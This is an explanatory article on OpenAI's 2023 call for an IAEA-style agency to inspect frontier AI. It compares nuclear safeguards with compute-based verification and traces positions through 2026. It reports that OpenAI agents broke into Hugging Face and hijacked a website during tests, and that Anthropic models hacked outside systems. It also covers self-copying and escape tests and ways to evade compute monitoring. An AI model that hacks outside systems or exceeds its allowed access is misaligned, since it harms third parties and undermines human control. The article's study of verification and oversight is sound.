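# OpenAI's call for an international agency to inspect frontier AI development

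## What did OpenAI propose in May 2023, and what does the IAEA do?

On 22 May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that an international authority should eventually inspect the most powerful AI projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, modelled the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. They published it in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post of about 800 words on OpenAI's website. OpenAI presented the post as "initial ideas" in a tweet quoted by International Business Times (2023) in *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA To Regulate*. That description was fair, since the post covers the whole inspection regime in one paragraph.

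The proposal arose from concern about where frontier AI is heading. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Such a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A training run is the computation that produces or updates the weights, and for a frontier model it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

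OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean future AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is itself a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI did not define superintelligence more precisely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out at the time. The closest it came was a forecast that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It isn't clear whether OpenAI considered that superintelligence or a stage on the way to it.

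### The three ideas

OpenAI first proposed that the leading developers coordinate so that superintelligence arrives safely and society has time to adapt to it. It suggested two ways to do this. Major governments could set up a joint project that includes many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. OpenAI gave the second option only half a sentence and did not specify a rate or a way to measure capability, both of which the limit would need.

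Next came the authority itself. We are likely, they wrote, to "eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold would answer to an international body with the power to:

- inspect AI systems;
- require audits, which are outside checks of whether a company follows stated rules, covering its records and practices as well as its models;
- test whether systems comply with safety standards;
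- restrict how widely a developer may deploy a system;
- set levels of security, presumably against the theft of weights among other things.

The authors' own list ends in "etc.", so they may have had further powers in mind.

The threshold would be a level of capability, or of resources such as compute. OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the scheme was practical. The implicit reasoning is that a very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which outsiders might notice. This doesn't settle whether inspection methods designed for uranium would work for computing.

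OpenAI also suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what an international agency might one day require. Individual countries could then put the rules into effect, and the agency itself would presumably come last. The voluntary step is important because it is the only part of the plan that OpenAI could carry out without waiting for a government.

The remaining idea was technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody knew how to do this, and OpenAI called it an open research question that it and others were working on. This gap also affects the proposed authority, because its inspectors would need safety standards to test against, and for superintelligence those standards would have to come from research that had not yet succeeded.

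### What the authors excluded, and why they would not stop

OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, which they called "burdensome". They judged the risks of the AI systems of 2023 to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. By their account, the regime would therefore not have covered any product that OpenAI sold at the time. The text is consistent with reading this limit either as sensible targeting or as a convenient place to draw the line.

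They added that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems. They admitted they did not know how to design a mechanism for this, and said they planned to experiment.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for building the technology despite its possible dangers. They expected it to lead to a much better world, with gains in education, creative work and economic growth. They also thought that stopping it would be risky and difficult, because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of developers keeps growing, and superintelligence is part of the path that technology is already on. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

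OpenAI's doubts about a ban are in some tension with its call for inspection. Falling costs and a growing number of developers make a ban harder to enforce, but they also make inspection harder, because an agency has to find every project above the threshold in order to inspect it. The two positions are consistent if only a handful of organisations can reach the threshold at any one time. Altman expected this, and had told the US Senate so the week before.

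### Altman's Senate testimony, six days earlier

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Most of what Altman said about regulation concerned an American agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project beyond a set level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator Lindsey Graham, thinking of how nuclear power plants are licensed, asked whether the agency should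 be able to put a company out of business, and Altman agreed that it clearly should.

Senator Richard Durbin asked how an international body could ever get authority over everyone who builds AI. Marcus said this was probably above his pay grade. Altman answered that the United States should lead and act first, but that "we do need something global", and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He conceded that the idea sounded naive, but he thought it was workable because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive GPUs (the processors that developers use for training) and the power that the United States has over the companies involved. Under this approach, the United States would set standards and use its leverage to get other countries to join them.

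Altman was less committed to a world body in his testimony than the later post suggests. When Graham objected that no scheme would work without China, Altman replied that "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as there were controls with global effect. The post he signed six days later called for an "international authority". But it was less explicit about licensing than Altman had been under oath, when he repeatedly endorsed licences. The post mentions them only in exempting smaller developers. This implies that developers above the threshold would need a licence, but the post does not say so directly.

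At the hearing, Altman also explained what he meant by a threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest line to draw was an amount of compute, though regulators would have to lower it as more efficient algorithms got more out of the same compute. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, but granted that this was harder. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Earlier in the hearing, he had listed existing models' ability to persuade and manipulate among his greatest concerns, so a persuasion threshold might have covered systems that the post placed below its threshold, depending on how strictly a regulator set it.

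Senator Josh Hawley asked about the open letter, then two months old, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He said that what mattered was audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model has to meet "before training". Those standards would apply much earlier than a test before release. OpenAI did not specify in its post at what stage inspectors would examine a model.

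Others at the hearing had doubts about regulators in general. Montgomery argued for rules on particular uses of AI and did not think a new agency was necessary. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, where the rules burden small companies so heavily that only big ones can comply. Altman wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that companies would easily outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He added that for every regulatory success one could think of five failures, and that this was true of the IAEA too.

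### What the proposal leaves open

Even read alongside the testimony, the post leaves large gaps. It does not specify whether states, companies, or both would join. It refers to "any effort" above the threshold, which sounds like direct authority over companies, but a company cannot sign a treaty, and an international body normally cannot enter a company's buildings without the consent of the government there. The post also does not address countries that decline to take part.

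The authority could "require" audits and "place restrictions", but OpenAI did not say what would happen to a developer that refused, or who would make it comply.

To "inspect systems" might mean putting questions to a finished model, as any customer can, or examining the weights, the training data and the logs of a training run while it is under way. Examining those materials would expose a company's most valuable secrets. A company could easily let inspectors question a finished model, but from that alone they could learn how the model behaves under test and little about how its developer built it or what else was in training.

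OpenAI gave the timing only as "eventually". It set no number for the threshold and named nobody to judge when a project had crossed it, so no event would clearly show that the time had come to create the agency.

### The IAEA

Governments answered most of these questions for nuclear energy in the 1950s. President Eisenhower proposed an agency to the United Nations in December 1953. An international conference adopted the IAEA Statute (1956) on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The agency's members are states. Those most advanced in nuclear technology have reserved seats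 on its Board of Governors, and the full membership elects the rest.

The agency's system for checking is called safeguards and consists of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. It depends on consent, since the IAEA applies safeguards only to projects it assists and where states have requested them by agreement. Most states have such agreements because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude one. Within that scope, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the nuclear material, and to the people who work with it. Staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports it to all members, the UN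 Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can cut off assistance, ask for materials back and suspend a member's privileges. Stronger measures are left to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

OpenAI's proposed authority would be stronger in one respect than the IAEA, on which it is modeled, because it could restrict the deployment of AI systems. The IAEA has no general power to decide how much nuclear technology a country may use. It can examine the design of a reactor in a project under its safeguards, but only to check that the reactor will not serve a military purpose, that it meets health and safety standards, and that safeguards will work there.

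The IAEA routinely carries out inspections on a large scale. In 2025 it conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Coverage is still uneven. According to the IAEA, 47 states in mid-2025 had yet to bring into force an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors broader information and access.

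Iran shows what happens when a state does not consent to inspections. Inspections there stopped completely after the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that September (IAEA, 2025). A year after the attacks, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Grossi interpreted an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran as requiring inspections, two days after Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the conflict. In late June 2026, Iran had still not told the agency how much of it survived or where it was.

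## Could inspectors check AI development as they check nuclear material?

Nuclear safeguards are largely bookkeeping. A state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check those records against the material. AI inspectors would also need something to count, and the most promising candidate is compute. Counting compute works fairly well for very large training runs, badly for small or hidden ones, and not at all for copies of a finished model.

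### How safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes how nuclear inspections work. Under the standard agreement, a state first reports all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports changes monthly, and each facility periodically takes inventory. Inspectors examine the records, make their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere, though they make some visits unannounced.

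How intensively inspectors check nuclear material depends on the significant quantity and the detection time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Detection time is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion before the state finishes making weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

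After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that annual inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

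The Protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a state ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. For example, the state might cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The arrangements must still let inspectors establish that there is no undeclared material or activity at the location.

Even with these powers, it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

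### What would AI inspectors count?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in a similar way. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers trained each declared model as they claim and that it has the properties the rules require. They would also have to confirm that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one.

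The declaration could be a list of hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to a facility's inventory of nuclear material would be a data centre's inventory of chips, memory and networking equipment, which the operator would submit in confidence. Krawec rated the feasibility of this as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it. A public database of company announcements, patents and shipping records scored high because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

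A compute threshold would serve as the significant quantity, but it has a weaker basis. The 8 kg figure comes from the amount of material needed to make a bomb, whereas a compute threshold is a guess about what models of a certain size will be able to do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a developer stayed under a limit doesn't prove that the limit makes anyone safer. There may also be no natural place to set the threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

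### A worked example

Suppose an agreement covers any training run of 10²⁶ operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 45 MW.

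Actual proposals vary enormously. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found four that specify limits. The point at which they would prohibit a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and one would also limit post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run, to 10²³. The same arithmetic gives very different targets for an inspector:

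| Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kW | Proposed limit on post-training |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kW | Lowest proposed limit on a training run |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | The example above |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW | Grok 4, the largest known run |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Highest proposed limit |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, made the estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Grok 4 already held the record for training compute in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted that developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the true record is probably much higher by now.

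The largest data centres are also now bigger than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest it tracks, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware and chips equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days, which is less time than the IAEA allows for converting plutonium metal. Under 5% of the site could finish the same run in three months. An agency could easily find the New Carlisle site, but it could not tell from an occasional visit or a satellite photograph which jobs the chips were running.

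Smaller sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. At about 1 MW, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a whole 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000 chips in the example.

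Sales records help narrow the search. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Those would be enough for about thirty runs like the one in the example. Coverage of the buildings is also improving. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, using only public or commercially available evidence.

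### What compute tracking misses

Improving efficiency is the most basic problem. The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, as Altman told the Senate, and each reduction brings in smaller facilities. Better chips also reduce the power use that could reveal a training run. Figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* imply about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent at a site in Abilene, Texas. For a Texas site due in 2028, Epoch AI projects 2 GW for 4.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.5 kW each. With the 2028 site's chips, the run in the example would need only about 15 MW, or less than 8 MW if the developer took six months.

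A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 H100s each would draw about 4.5 MW apiece, below the level that satellites reliably detect. A secret run split this way would be slower and more awkward than one in a single building, because the sites have to exchange data throughout. But companies have commercial reasons to solve that problem, and training across several campuses is a growing focus for the industry, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

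Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. A limit of 10²³ operations on post-training would apply to work that 32 chips can do in three months, and no outside observer would notice 32 chips. Developers can also get better results without further training by giving the model better tools or more time to compute each answer. An inspector who checks only the main run could therefore approve a model that later becomes much more capable.

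Copying defeats this kind of accounting. Someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to train it, and running a model takes far less computing hardware than creating it. In a 2024 article on AI and the atomic bomb, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that outsiders can often notice the movement of reactors, fuel and centrifuges, while almost nobody can stop the spread of an openly released model.

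### Objections to the nuclear model

Within weeks of OpenAI's proposal, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the same kind of governance to work. An AI Frontiers commentary argued that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones into China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up.

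Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. An agency could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. I don't think these views really contradict each other, since the critics are thinking about the long run and Koopmanschap and Barten about the next few years.

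Tracking AI chips would not let an agency recover a stolen model, so the agency would have to act before or during training and require strong security for the model's weights.

Ian Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that states would not act together on AI until they agreed on the danger. Nuclear safeguards developed because states agreed that nuclear weapons were an urgent threat, but he wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Baker and colleagues reply that a shock can produce agreement quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did between rivals. This largely concedes Stewart's point, because the agency might have to wait for a disaster or a near miss.

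The IAEA also has an easier set of states to inspect, because only states without nuclear weapons have a duty to accept safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily open some civilian facilities to inspection, but their weapons programmes stay outside the system. An AI agency with the same exemption would be unable to inspect most of the work it was set up to check, since the leading developers are in the United States and China. START may be a closer precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's strategic nuclear forces, and each accepted the intrusion because it got the same access in return.

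North Korea is the standard example of a state abandoning inspections. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The IAEA could report this but not prevent it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, found the same weakness in the body that polices chemical weapons. That body suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

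Expelling inspectors would give other countries less time to respond in the case of AI than in the case of nuclear weapons. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test nearly four years after it expelled inspectors, whereas a country that already had a large data centre could complete a major training run in weeks. Defenders of inspection can still argue that an expulsion serves as a warning, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation.

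### Protecting secrets, and which checks could start now

Inspectors can measure plutonium without learning how to design a bomb, but the AI weights, code and training data they would need to check are themselves the secrets, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original. Managed access would therefore have to do more than cover up equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that secure devices inside the data centre analyse this material and give inspectors only the results. They warn that a badly designed system could leak secrets or concentrate power, and they would apply the checks only to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

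Their plan has six layers, so that a cheat who defeats one may still fail at another. Three depend on people:

- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by states.

Whistleblower programmes could start soon and need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because a small, loyal group might keep a secret or lie successfully.

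The other three layers use hardware. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could intercept the data chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a site has done, while a separate, trusted set of chips reruns samples of the declared training to check whether the results match. This last method is the closest to nuclear accounting, since it would reveal unexplained computing much as that accounting reveals missing plutonium. But all three layers need further research or new equipment, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until there is substantial progress.

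Researchers are working on parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which avoids having to trust every chip. The recordings would provide raw evidence for later checks, but the method is not meant to find undeclared data centres.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspection visits to data centres, chip factories and storage sites as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Auditors can also confirm where chips are by directing a live video tour, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as relatively established. That paper suggests using export controls to try out methods that a wider agreement might later need.

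Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. But that access also exposes more secrets, which developers and governments will resist. Where inspectors still cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Inspectors can verify this much more easily than a training run, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

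## What have OpenAI, other AI companies and governments said since?

OpenAI still supports an international body for AI, but by September 2026 it had largely dropped the powers to inspect, audit and restrict from its international proposals and was instead asking for technical standards that each government could choose whether to adopt. Over the same period it became much more willing to discuss slowing AI development, which its leaders had covered in half a sentence in 2023. The US government, whose support such a body would need, rejected new global governance structures.

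### The retreat from licensing, 2023 to early 2026

In June 2023, a month after OpenAI's post, Time reported that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that brings strict legal duties. This is poor evidence that the call for an agency was insincere, because the lobbying came earlier and concerned a much weaker model.

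California's SB 1047 would have put parts of OpenAI's 2023 plan into law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. OpenAI's argument was consistent with wanting national or international rules, but no federal equivalent existed, so the audits did not become law anywhere in the United States.

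Altman also changed his position on licences. In 2023 he volunteered the idea of a regulator that could grant and revoke them. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him a leading question about how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a heavy-handed process of prior government approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave different advice for two possible futures. If AI develops like earlier technologies, most developers should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and OpenAI thought this approach suited the AI of the time. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, OpenAI did not expect typical regulation to achieve much. It suggested working with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving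 AI. OpenAI still wanted to exempt ordinary AI and have leading companies agree on safety principles, but it now proposed cooperation between national agencies instead of a single authority.

Altman was still using the nuclear comparison in February 2026, when he said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to changing circumstances. He described a coordinating role, whereas OpenAI's 2023 list of tasks for such an agency began with inspection.

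### A US-led forum, June and July 2026

In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) listed international governance bodies among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin to consider. It went further on US policy, writing that Congress should require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI also agreed that week to let the US government review its models before release under a voluntary order from President Trump, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

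Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist since Sutskever's departure, put the case more strongly in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not mention any power to inspect, audit or test, or explain how anyone would check that a developer had slowed down. They also planned for AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would tend to speed up development.

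Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

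The offer of access was new, and it resembles the IAEA's power to withdraw its help from states that break the terms. A forum that controlled access to the best models could punish members by withdrawing it. The forum would have much less power over countries that build their own models, above all China, which also has little reason to join a US-led body.

Altman still wanted the forum to have authority over companies, acting as a "governance mechanism over the labs". But SiliconANGLE pointed out that outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centres where companies train frontier models. Shortly before, the G7 countries had discussed common standards with AI executives at a summit in France. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution advised the G7 countries to accept the industry's help only if any agreement was enforceable.

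### September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's statements became more urgent after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Stanciuc recounted in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) that the break-in happened in July during an internal test. Other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that company officials had known about the website for weeks and kept quiet. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had by then disclosed four cases of its own models hacking outside systems during tests.

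On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*. He believed no company had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies' own safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. His plan was close to the 2023 proposal, with standards, audits and perhaps an international enforcer, but it was stricter in that the bars would apply to developing a model as well as deploying it.

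OpenAI's official position was more cautious about international oversight. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most capable systems, much as the 2023 post had exempted everyone below its threshold. Other countries would adopt "compatible" approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported, and said the reason was the recent jump in capabilities. Euronews reported the change under the headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

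The international plan followed on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and the AI safety institutes of ten other countries. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, described three areas that the standards could cover:

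- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research inside a company runs autonomously;
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents.

All three were additions to the 2023 list. But OpenAI also wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI was therefore no longer calling for an international body that could restrict deployment or force an unwilling company to do anything. According to Constantin, OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as precedents, but not the IAEA. In both fields, countries share technical standards and keep their authority.

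Altman addressed the UN Security Council two days later, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Stanciuc, Altman asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Countries could verify compliance only if companies gave them access, and the standards proposal would let each government decide whether to require that access. Altman also argued that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control, returning to his 2023 view that safety standards should apply before training.

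He told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

### Limits on capability, November 2026

In 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting how fast frontier capability grows, but did not say how to measure that growth. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is easy to compute, but companies would have to agree on which text to use. Like compute thresholds, it can miss improvements that developers make after the main training run.

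On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 post, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for placing "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also offered a starting point for shared safety standards. The 2023 post had proposed limits on the pace of development and on the deployment of risky systems, but not on capability itself.

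### What other companies want

Anthropic has asked for stronger checks than OpenAI on some points. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. SiliconANGLE called this more prescriptive than Altman's forum. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had until then mostly sought transparency laws, export controls and better data. He thought these were not enough, but that little more had been politically possible.

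In September, Amodei published a three-part plan for slowing frontier development, which he summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. The embedded evaluators are the closest any of these plans comes to resident inspectors, although an inspector who answers to a treaty body would be more independent of the company. At the Security Council, Amodei also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do.

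In the November essay, Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over how fast the frontier advances. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This makes the Chinese part of his plan difficult, because China would have to agree to limits, and presumably to checks on them, while the United States tried to keep it behind.

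In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also suggested a body like the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, to monitor unsafe AI projects. He proposed it together with an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a kind of technical United Nations where many countries would decide how to use the technology. Like OpenAI in 2023, he did not specify how the monitoring body would get access.

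Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have mainly committed to voluntary national measures. Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised the terms critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* named Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed that the public needs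 to be confident the technology works as intended.

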